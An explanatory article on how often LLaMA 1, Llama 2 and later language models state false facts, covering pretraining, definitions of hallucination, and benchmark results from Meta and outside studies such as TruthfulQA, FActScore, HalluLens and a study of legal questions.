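# Factual errors in LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and later language models

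## The models compared and the ways factual errors are counted

LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 are large language models, which are programs that generate text. Meta released them in February and July 2023. Both were open-weight models, so people outside Meta could download the trained parameters and test the models on their own machines. Meta intended LLaMA 1 for approved researchers only, but a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks within about a week. Outside testers found, as Meta's own staff had, that the models often produced false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. A factual error is a statement by a model that is false about the world. The measured frequency of these errors, and whether later models seem to make fewer, depends partly on the models and partly on how testers count errors.

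### How a language model comes to state facts

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers split a large body of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 share a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token would get a higher probability next time. The largest LLaMA 1 model has about 65 billion parameters. Meta repeated the adjustment over more than a trillion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) estimate in *LLaMA* that this took about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors for the largest model.

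A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If the training text often continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", training adjusts the model's parameters to make "Paris" more probable there, because this improves its predictions. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns the structure of language and a great deal about the world. Nothing in training marks a sentence as true, so a myth that many websites repeat becomes more probable in the same way as a fact.

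The model also produces answers on subjects that its training text barely covered. It assigns a probability to every token, and the software that runs it picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research on such errors, gives the example of a model asked to name the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answered Queen Urraca of Castile, who was his wife. The right answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. Next-token prediction rewards only how well a token fits the text, and a royal name from the right period fits very well.

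A base model has been through pretraining only. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Testers usually put a few solved questions before the real one to prompt an answer. A chat model is a base model that has been through post-training, which turns it into an assistant. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps for Llama 2-Chat. Meta first trained the base model on example prompts with good responses. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, and Meta trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer they would prefer. Meta then trained the chat model further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

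Post-training matters for factual errors mainly because it can teach a model to decline to answer. A base model is unlikely to answer a trivia question with "I don't know", since that answer is rare in the text it imitates. Meta released LLaMA 1 only as base models, but released Llama 2 and later generations as both base and chat models, so a careless comparison between generations can end up comparing a base model with a chat model.

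### Four generations of Llama

The table lists the main releases. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Generation | Release | Sizes | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 | February 2023 | 7B, 13B | 1.0 trillion |
| LLaMA 1 | February 2023 | 33B, 65B | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2.0 trillion |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15 trillion (15.6 trillion for 405B) |
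| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109B, of which 17B active | about 40 trillion, including images and video |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400B, of which 17B active | about 22 trillion, including images and video |

Meta also trained a 34B version of Llama 2 and published its scores, but did not release the model for lack of time to test its safety. Meta released two smaller updates, Llama 3.2 and 3.3, in late 2024.

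These counts are less reliable than they appear. The Llama 2 paper gives 2.0 trillion tokens for those models, but a year later the Llama Team gave 1.8 trillion. For Llama 4, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) puts the overall training mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens. The separate figures for Scout and Maverick come from Meta's later disclosures, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. The Llama 4 totals include image and video tokens, so they don't show that Scout was trained on nearly three times as much text as Llama 3. Text-only counts also include repeated text. LLaMA 1 was trained on most of its text once, but on Wikipedia and its book collections about twice.

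Parameter counts also mean something different for Llama 4. Models up to Llama 3 use every parameter to produce every token. Llama 4 is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a fraction of the network. Its Maverick model stores 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token, so neither number is directly comparable to Llama 2's 70 billion.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between LLaMA 1 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are nearly the same size. The training text grew about fifteenfold, from roughly 150 tokens per parameter to nearly 1,900. Even so, a difference between the two models does not measure the effect of more text alone. The Llama Team credited their gains to better and more varied data as well as to scale, and only about half of the Llama 3 tokens were general knowledge. The rest were mathematics, code and languages other than English.

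Llama 4 was the last Llama generation. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its own products with a new model, Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model took over the Meta AI app and website on 8 April and began to reach WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger in May. Fortune (2026) noted at the launch that outsiders could not download it, unlike the Llama models. Meta returned to open weights on 15 October with a model of 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Neither announcement gives a token count, so the table's last column stops at Llama 4.

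### What "hallucination" covers

The usual word for a model's false statements is "hallucination". Researchers in fields such as machine translation and summarisation used it before large language models appeared, for output that was nonsense or that departed from the source text. Zhang and colleagues argue that the meaning has widened considerably since then. It now covers at least three kinds of failure that need different tests.

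One is being false about the world, as with the mother of Afonso II. To catch it, a tester needs a trustworthy outside reference.

Another kind of error is departing from a document that the user supplied. In an example from the same survey, a user asks for a summary of a paragraph that begins "My friend Hill and I", and the model's summary is about Lucas. The survey also includes its own test of Llama 3.1 70B, which was given several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned. A tester needs only the document to check for this kind of error, and an answer that departs from it counts as an error even if it is true.

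The third is inventing details about things that do not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, asked models about made-up entities, including an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" and a printer from the brand "JetPrintIMIO". A good answer admits that the model does not know of any such thing. Llama 3.1 405B failed to do this in 7% of cases, GPT-4o in 42% and the small Mistral 7B in 86%. GPT-4o did worse than Llama 3.1 405B here even though it answered more questions about real things correctly, with 53% right against 32% on a test drawn from Wikipedia.

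Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" should cover. Bang and colleagues would limit it to output that conflicts with the model's training text or the user's input, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter, "factuality". For example, if a model whose training text ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination under their definition because it matches the training text. Zhang and colleagues include any output that conflicts with established knowledge or that nobody can verify, though they grant that an unverifiable idea for a research paper may do no harm.

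One practical argument for the narrower definition is that the two problems need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure makes it invent less but adds nothing to its knowledge, while giving it documents to consult adds knowledge. However, outside testers can seldom search a model's whole training text to check whether its answers agree with it. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that nearly every advanced model has trained on it. A user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs it checked against the facts, whatever the training text contained.

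### The main measures

The oldest measure in regular use is exact match on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its parameters alone, without documents or web search. The tester compares the model's short answer with a list of accepted answers, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and gives one point for a match and none otherwise. LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 were both tested this way on Natural Questions, which uses queries people typed into Google, and TriviaQA, which uses questions from trivia quizzes.

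Exact match is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, but it is crude. A correct answer in an unlisted wording scores zero, as do "I don't know" and a confident falsehood. The score also depends on how many solved examples precede the question. In the LLaMA 1 paper, the 65B model scored 23.8% on Natural Questions with no examples and 39.9% with 64. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so much of the difference must come from the examples showing what form the answer should take. Scores are therefore comparable only when the number of examples is the same.

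TruthfulQA uses questions in 38 categories designed to elicit common false beliefs, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing literally false, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The test therefore also has a truthful-and-informative score, which is the share of answers that meet both criteria. For LLaMA 1, Meta used other language models to mark the answers, so the scores also reflect the markers' mistakes. Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA as a test of factuality because it mostly detects human falsehoods that a model reproduces faithfully from its training data. A good score is weak evidence about whether a model invents details such as the birthplace of an obscure chemist.

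A long answer, such as a biography of thirty sentences, is rarely right or wrong as a whole, so testers split it into single claims, check each one against a reference such as Wikipedia, and report the share that the reference supports. If a model makes 40 claims and the reference supports 30, the score is 75%. A model can raise this share by writing little and making only claims that are unlikely to be wrong. HalluLens therefore also reports a second score, which rises with the number of supported claims, up to 32. Among the 13 models in that study, Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest share of supported claims, 65%, but the second-lowest score for the number of supported claims.

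Newer question-and-answer tests sort each response into one of three bins: right, wrong or declined. Declining, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention. Three measures follow from the counts:

- Accuracy is the number right divided by all questions. It shows how much the model can correctly produce, and ignores what it does with the rest.
- The hallucination rate, in the sense used by AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, is the number wrong divided by the number wrong plus the number declined. It shows how often the model answers anyway when it does not have the right answer.
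- Correct minus wrong subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones and expresses the result per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero.

HalluLens also reports a "hallucination rate", but defines it differently, as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted.

### One set of answers, several rankings

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right, gets 50 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Model B gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong, and declines to answer 60.

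| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ wrong and declined) | 83% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 56% | 50% |
| Correct minus wrong | −10 | 0 |

A has twice the accuracy of B. It also has more than three times the hallucination rate, because it guessed on 50 of the 60 questions it could not get right, while B guessed on 20 of 80. B scores higher on correct minus wrong answers, with zero. The two have nearly the same share of wrong answers among the questions they attempted.

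Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, A scores 40 − 50*k* and B scores 20 − 20*k*, so A scores higher only when *k* is below two-thirds. Someone who checks every answer before using it should prefer A, because a wrong answer does them little harm. For someone who acts on the answers unchecked, a wrong answer may well do more harm than a right one does good, so B is the safer choice.

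Under plain accuracy *k* is zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, and a developer who wants a high score has no reason to train a model to abstain. Under correct minus wrong, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half.

The hallucination rate describes how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge. Without the model's accuracy, it gives little indication of how often a user will meet an error. A model that declines every question scores 0%, and one that never declines scores 100% if it makes a single mistake, even if it answers the other 99 questions correctly.

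Real models differ as much as the invented ones. On the HalluLens test of short Wikipedia questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the time and was right on 9% of all questions, while GPT-4o declined 4% and was right on 53%. Bang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 48% for the Llama model and 45% for GPT-4o, so the two look about equally unreliable by that measure. Dividing each model's wrong answers by the questions it declined or got wrong gives about 9% for the Llama model and 91% for GPT-4o. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage correct gives about 1 for the Llama model and 9 for GPT-4o, which puts GPT-4o ahead again.

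Scores also depend on chance, because a different set of questions could give a different result. The Llama Team give each simple score *S* on a test of *N* questions a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*). With 100 questions, A's accuracy of 40% has a margin of almost 10 points either way, and a ten-point gap in correct minus wrong could easily be luck. With 5,000 questions, the size of the HalluLens set, the margin on a score of 40% is 1.4 points. The formula doesn't account for other sources of error, such as mistakes in the answer key. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their machine-written answers and found 2.8% of them wrong.

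Exact-match scores for LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 give the share of correct answers and group all other responses together. Calculating a hallucination rate or a correct-minus-wrong score therefore requires the individual answers.

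## What Meta's own tests showed for LLaMA 1 and Llama 2

Meta tested its early base models for factual errors with closed-book quizzes, which measured how many facts a model could produce, and TruthfulQA, which measured how often it repeated popular myths. Meta ran both tests again for the Llama 2 paper with a different set-up, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the LLaMA 1 paper.

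### Closed-book questions

The table gives LLaMA 1's exact-match scores in percent. The column headings show how many solved examples came before each question.

| Model | Natural Questions, 0 | Natural Questions, 64 | TriviaQA, 0 | TriviaQA, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16.8 | 26.1 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| 13B | 20.1 | 31.9 | 56.6 | 64.0 |
| 33B | 24.9 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| 65B | 23.8 | 39.9 | 68.2 | 73.0 |

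Even with 64 examples, the largest model gave no accepted answer to six in ten of the Google queries and about a quarter of the trivia questions. These were strong results for early 2023. With the same number of examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 29.9% on Natural Questions with 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM 39.6% with 540 billion. LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3 with less than a tenth of its parameters. Touvron and colleagues took the GPT-3 and PaLM scores from those models' own papers, so the small gap between LLaMA 65B and PaLM is weak evidence that either model is better.

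The examples added 16 points to the 65B model's score on Natural Questions but only 5 on TriviaQA. Trivia questions usually call for a single name, so a model probably needs less help with the form of the answer. With no examples, the smaller 33B model beat the 65B model on Natural Questions by about a point, but with one example the 65B model led, 31.0% to 28.3%. This fits the same explanation, since one solved question can hardly have taught the 65B model the answers to the others.

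Larger models generally scored higher in the table, but not only because of their size. Meta also trained the 33B and 65B models on 40% more text than the 7B and 13B models. It is fairer to compare models trained on the same amount of text. With 64 examples in the prompt, going from 7B to 13B added about 6 points on each test. Going from 33B to 65B added 3.9 points on Natural Questions and 2.6 on TriviaQA.

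### How TruthfulQA works

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models for "imitative falsehoods", its term for false answers that are probable given the training text. Better training on web text might make these errors more common. GPT-3 repeated the knuckle-cracking myth, for example, probably because it imitated its training text well. It also answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 (the right answer is 152,643), but that was likely because it had not learned multiplication well enough.

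Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on GPT-3 175B, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source.

The test uses a strict standard of literal truth, so GPT-3's advice to invite a suspected vampire in and stake them counts as false. It scores informativeness separately. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% of GPT-3's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative.

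A human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully and 87% both truthfully and informatively. The participant had a suggested two minutes per question and could use the internet, so these are not closed-book scores.

Because human marking is expensive, Lin and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers to judge whether an answer was true, and a similar model to judge whether it was informative. The truth judge matched human markers' judgements on 90–96% of answers from models left out of its training data. Meta used judges of this kind in both papers.

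In the LLaMA 1 paper, the share of truthful answers rose from 33% for the 7B model to 57% for the 65B model, and the share that were both truthful and informative from 29% to 53%. Touvron and colleagues wrote that these scores were higher than GPT-3's, but that the rate of correct answers was still low and their model was "likely to hallucinate incorrect answers".

The comparison with GPT-3 is biased in LLaMA's favor. GPT-3 175B scored 25% for truth and informativeness together, below even LLaMA 7B, but more than half of the test questions had passed a filter that removed questions that were easy for GPT-3. DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), had already warned that GPT-3 175B would score lower on the test for this reason.

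### Popular falsehoods and breadth of knowledge

TruthfulQA is a poor measure of how many facts a model knows. It covers only subjects people hold false beliefs about, and the correct answer is often just that the belief is wrong.

A model that learned more from its training text could even score lower. In the 2021 tests, the largest model in each family was generally the least truthful. In one open family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest said you would get seven years of bad luck.

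Larger LLaMA 1 models, by contrast, scored higher. Lin and colleagues returned to the question in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025) and reported that scores now seem to improve with size even among base models, though they were unsure how far this held for free-form answers without examples. One possible reason for the change is that web text contains debunkings as well as myths, and larger models may be better at inferring that they should give the debunking in a question-and-answer format. Meta did not test this idea in its papers.

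Knowledge therefore does affect the score. Lin and colleagues say that performance on TruthfulQA depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", and they stress that the test covers only a narrow part of truthfulness. In the Llama 2 paper, Falcon 40B, another open-weight model, scored higher than LLaMA 13B on closed-book questions (56.7% against 52.6%) but slightly lower on TruthfulQA (40.4% against 41.7%).

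### Disputed labels and leaked answers

Some of the test's reference answers are open to dispute. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and the researcher disagreed with their labels on 7% of them. They also marked 6% of the human participant's answers as false. They suspected that haste explained some of these disagreements. They argued that the rate was too low to affect their main results because the scores of the models they compared mostly differed by more than that. The scores of LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 often differ by less.

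Bang and colleagues criticised TruthfulQA more harshly in 2025. They found that it contained incorrect reference answers and that its scoring penalised models too heavily. They also judged that it was no longer useful for telling models apart, because its questions had appeared in training data.

That last problem is probably smaller for LLaMA 1 than for later models. The main web crawls, which supplied 67% of its training mixture, date from 2017 to 2020, before the test existed. However, Meta also trained it on scientific papers and on code from GitHub, where Lin and colleagues had posted the questions, and gives no dates for either source. Meta describes Llama 2's training text only as a new mix of public online data, so leaked questions are harder to rule out.

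Another weakness of a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is that the answers can give clues. Each question originally had one right answer and several wrong ones, which were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. After the researcher Alex Turner drew attention to this, Lin and colleagues made a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, which makes the trick impossible. Nearly all the models they tried did better on the new version. The researchers concluded that models had not relied much on the trick and that earlier scores were probably valid.

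In the new version, too, the wording of an answer gives clues to whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of each answer's wording, such as its length and its counts of negations and hedging words. Without access to the questions, the classifier sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count. They acknowledge that negation is partly a legitimate clue, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no". They have released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the classifier does little better than chance.

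Meta's published TruthfulQA scores for LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 come from free-form answers, so the models had no options to exploit. The flaw does affect the multiple-choice scores on many public leaderboards, and those scores are not comparable with Meta's.

### The two generations at matched size

Meta tested LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 with the same internal software for the Llama 2 paper, so that paper is the best source for comparing them. In the table, the TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. "World knowledge" is Meta's term for the average score on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with five examples in the prompt.

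| LLaMA 1 → Llama 2 | Tokens (trillions) | TruthfulQA | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B → 7B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 27.42 → 33.29 | 46.2 → 48.9 |
| 13B → 13B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 41.74 → 41.86 | 52.6 → 55.4 |
| 33B → 34B | 1.4 → 2.0 | 44.19 → 43.45 | 58.4 → 58.7 |
| 65B → 70B | 1.4 → 2.0 | 48.71 → 50.18 | 60.5 → 63.6 |

In the text, Touvron and colleagues single out the 7B model, reporting a 21.37% increase in truthfulness and informativeness. That increase is relative to the original score of 27.42, which rose by 5.87 percentage points. No other size improved nearly as much.

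Out of 817 questions, Llama 2 gave 48 more true and informative answers than LLaMA 1 at 7B, one more at 13B, six fewer at 34B and 12 more at 70B. If the two scores in each pair are treated as independent samples, a difference of fewer than about 36 to 40 questions could be chance, and only the 7B gain is larger than that. Both models were tested on the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect smaller differences, but Meta published only the totals. The judge models add further uncertainty. At the error rates Lin and colleagues found for their own judge models, a judge would mislabel between 33 and 82 of the 817 answers, though many of those mistakes would cancel out.

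Llama 2 did slightly worse than LLaMA 1 on truth alone at two of the four sizes. The share of true answers fell from 45.78% to 45.65% at 13B, and from 48.71% for the 33B LLaMA 1 to 46.14% for the 34B Llama 2.

These base models also rarely avoided a question. LLaMA 65B gave 398 answers that were true and informative, 398 that were false, and only 21 that were true but uninformative. The post-trained chat versions of Llama 2 did better, with 57–67% of answers true and informative, depending on model size.

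Llama 2 improved more consistently on world knowledge, with a gain at every size, but the gains were modest. The share of questions without an accepted answer fell from 39.5% for LLaMA 1 65B to 36.4% for Llama 2 70B, or about one fewer miss in every thirteen. For the 7B models, it was about one in twenty.

The gains in world-knowledge scores did not follow the amount of training text added. Meta doubled the number of tokens for the 7B and 13B models, and their scores rose by 2.7 and 2.8 points. It added about 43% more tokens for the two larger sizes, and one gained 3.1 points while the other gained only 0.3.

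Besides training Llama 2 on more text, Meta cleaned the data more thoroughly, changed the mix of sources to favour factual ones, doubled the length of text the model could take in at once, and made the largest model about 7% bigger. These results therefore can't isolate the effect of more text. The 34B model may also have turned out badly, since it scored below the smaller 13B model in mathematics too (24.2% against 28.7%).

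### Three scores for one model

The clearest evidence that test set-up matters comes from LLaMA 1. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (*How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023) mainly studied fine-tuning, but they also ran TruthfulQA on the original base models. The table compares their results with Meta's two sets of results for the same models. All three columns give the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

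| LLaMA 1 model | LLaMA 1 paper | Llama 2 paper | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 29 | 27.42 | 23.6 |
| 13B | 41 | 41.74 | 26.2 |
| 33B | 48 | 44.19 | 28.3 |
| 65B | 53 | 48.71 | 31.2 |

The 65B model scores 53% in the LLaMA 1 paper but 31.2% in the outside study, and its lead over the 7B model shrinks from 24 points to fewer than 8. The main text of the outside study swaps the 7B and 13B scores, but its appendix gives them in the order shown here. The appendix must be right, because its separate figures for the 13B model's truth and informativeness (30.8% and 95.1%) rule out a combined score as low as 23.6%.

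Most of the gap between the scores in the Llama 2 paper and the outside study comes from how many true answers counted as informative. In Meta's test, 51.3% of the 65B model's answers were true, and nearly all of those were also informative. Wang and colleagues found 45.2% true, but their judge rated almost a third of those uninformative. The combined scores differ by 17.5 points, with about 6 points due to the lower share of true answers and more than 11 due to true answers rated uninformative.

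The cause is less clear. Both teams put six question-and-answer pairs before each question, but the pairs may have differed. Meta sampled from likely tokens with very little randomness, while Wang and colleagues always took the most probable one, which should rarely change an answer much. Wang and colleagues also stored the models' parameters at lower precision to save time, and found that this had a negligible effect on performance. More plausible causes are the judges, which each team trained separately, the prompts, and the way each team trimmed the answers before marking. Meta's two papers also used different judges, since the ones for Llama 2 date from June 2023, after LLaMA 1's release.

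Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had not seen any of its questions in the prompt, and suspected that including some would make a model look more truthful than it is. They allowed unrelated trivia, which their own standard prompt contained. Meta describes the six question-answer pairs in its Llama 2 prompt only as "random", so it is unclear whether any came from TruthfulQA.

ChatGPT's score changed much less between the two later studies, from 78.5% in Meta's test to 75.2% in the outside one. One comparison is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have updated ChatGPT between the tests. Still, a base model's scores may well be more sensitive to the set-up, because it depends on the prompt to show that an answer is wanted.

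The set-up also affects how much progress appears between generations. Meta found almost no difference on TruthfulQA between the two 13B models, but Wang and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points, from 26.2% to 31.1%. At 7B they found a gain of 3.1 points, about half of Meta's. Mixing scores from different papers is even more misleading, since Llama 2 70B's 50.18% looks like a decline from LLaMA 65B's 53% in the first paper but a gain of 19 points over the 31.2% in the outside study.

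Closed-book scores have the same problem, even though no judge model is involved. In the LLaMA 1 paper, the 65B model scored 35.0% on Natural Questions and 72.6% on TriviaQA with five examples, an average of 53.8%. The Llama 2 paper reports an average of 60.5% for the same model, and the averages for the three smaller models also rise by about 7 points. The change probably comes from TriviaQA. With one example, LLaMA 65B scored 71.6% on TriviaQA in the first paper and Llama 2 70B scored 85.0% in the second, while their Natural Questions scores were only 2 points apart. A different selection of trivia questions or looser answer matching could explain the increase. When Meta tested both models the same way, Llama 2's average over the two quizzes was 3.1 points higher, a much smaller gain than the difference of more than 13 points between those TriviaQA scores suggests.

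## What outside testers found in the answers of early models

Meta's tests of LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 mostly called for a name, a date or a sentence. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers tested early models on tasks closer to what people use chatbots for, such as writing a biography or answering a question about a court case. Most also tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The commercial models usually made fewer errors than the open-weight ones, but the errors were of the same kinds and the error rates were still high.

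### Biographies checked claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for short biographies and measured how many of the claims Wikipedia supported. Three of the nine researchers worked at Meta, but the test covered models from many developers. Each prompt was "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of one of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen from five levels of prominence and four regions of the world.

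InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, split each biography into claims that each contained one piece of information, and human workers corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers then consulted English Wikipedia and labelled every claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". A model's score is the average share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote. Refusals do not affect the score.

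For example, one sentence from a biography of Ylona Garcia, a performer on Philippine television, names three programmes in which she had supposedly appeared and contains eight claims.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| One of them was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
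| Garcia was in *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight claims have support, so the sentence scores 50%. All claims count equally, so the fact that *ASAP* is a television programme matters as much as Garcia's appearance in it. Wikipedia supports only one of the three appearances. The two irrelevant claims elaborate on the unsupported appearances, and they lower the score from 67% to 50% even if they are true.

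"Not supported" does not always mean false, because Wikipedia is incomplete. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the rest of the web for evidence. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The scores therefore overstate the number of falsehoods, though probably not by much.

InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. InstructGPT almost never declined to write a biography, while ChatGPT declined 14% of the time. The average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 claims, so around 14 of them were unsupported or irrelevant. Discarding every sentence with an unsupported claim would also have removed supported claims, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both.

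Perplexity AI, which combined a language model with a search engine, scored 71.5%. It could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Irrelevant claims made up 14.8% of the total and unsupported ones 11.1%. The irrelevant claims often appeared because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. In one published example, it was asked for a biography of John Estes and described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*.

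All three systems became less accurate towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because training text mentions basic facts such as nationality and profession more often, and because an early mistake leads to later ones. Quizzes with one-word answers, like those Meta used, would not reveal errors caused by earlier mistakes.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of the test. It retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. One version uses ChatGPT. The other uses a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and counts a claim as true only if it also passes a statistical check.

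They ran both versions on biographies that 12 models wrote of 500 other people. Five of the models were fine-tuned versions of LLaMA 1. Alpaca was trained on example answers produced with InstructGPT, and Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The scores below come from the test's code release, Min (2023).

| Model | Biographies written (%) | Claims per biography | Score, ChatGPT judge (%) | Score, LLaMA judge (%) |
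|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 59.9 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 37.0 | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 46.3 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8 | 27.7 | 52.8 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100.0 | 16.6 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 40.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100.0 | 17.4 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |

The LLaMA-based assistants scored well below ChatGPT but above the other open models in the test, and Alpaca 65B scored slightly above InstructGPT. Among the other open models, MPT Chat 7B scored 30.1% and StableLM 7B 17.3% with ChatGPT as the judge. Alpaca's score rose by about eight points with each increase in size. Its fine-tuning data were similar at every size, so most of that gain probably came from the base models. These differed in more than size, because Meta had trained the 65B model on more text.

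Models with similar scores can produce very different answers. Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B scored about a point apart, but Vicuna wrote three times as much. Multiplying each model's score by its number of claims gives roughly 8 supported and 9 unsupported claims per biography for Alpaca, and 24 supported and 27 unsupported for Vicuna. Vicuna 13B also declined to write nearly a quarter of the biographies, while Alpaca never declined.

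The automatic scores are better for ranking models than for measuring any one model's accuracy. Min and colleagues report an error of less than two points, but only with the better judge for each model. On ChatGPT's hand-checked biographies, the ChatGPT judge gave 65.1%, while the human score was 58.3%. The LLaMA judge nearly matched the human score for ChatGPT but scored Perplexity AI ten points too low. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, so the large gaps in the table are probably real, but the order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT depends on the judge.

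### Questions about American court cases

The largest of these studies, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), put more than 800,000 closed-book legal questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the 13B chat version of Llama 2. It drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where trials take place.

Nine of the 14 kinds of question had answers in existing legal databases. For these, the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, and abstentions don't count as wrong. The overall rate was 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. The table gives some of the separate rates, in percent, from runs with three solved examples in the prompt.

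| Question | Court | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | Supreme | 18.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 100.0 |
| Which court decided it? | District | 83.1 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | Supreme | 79.9 | 83.0 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | Supreme | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Which case does the opinion cite? | Supreme | 82.8 | 91.6 | 95.3 | 99.3 |

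Three of the models did no better than random guessing at saying whether the Supreme Court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, and GPT-4 did only a little better.

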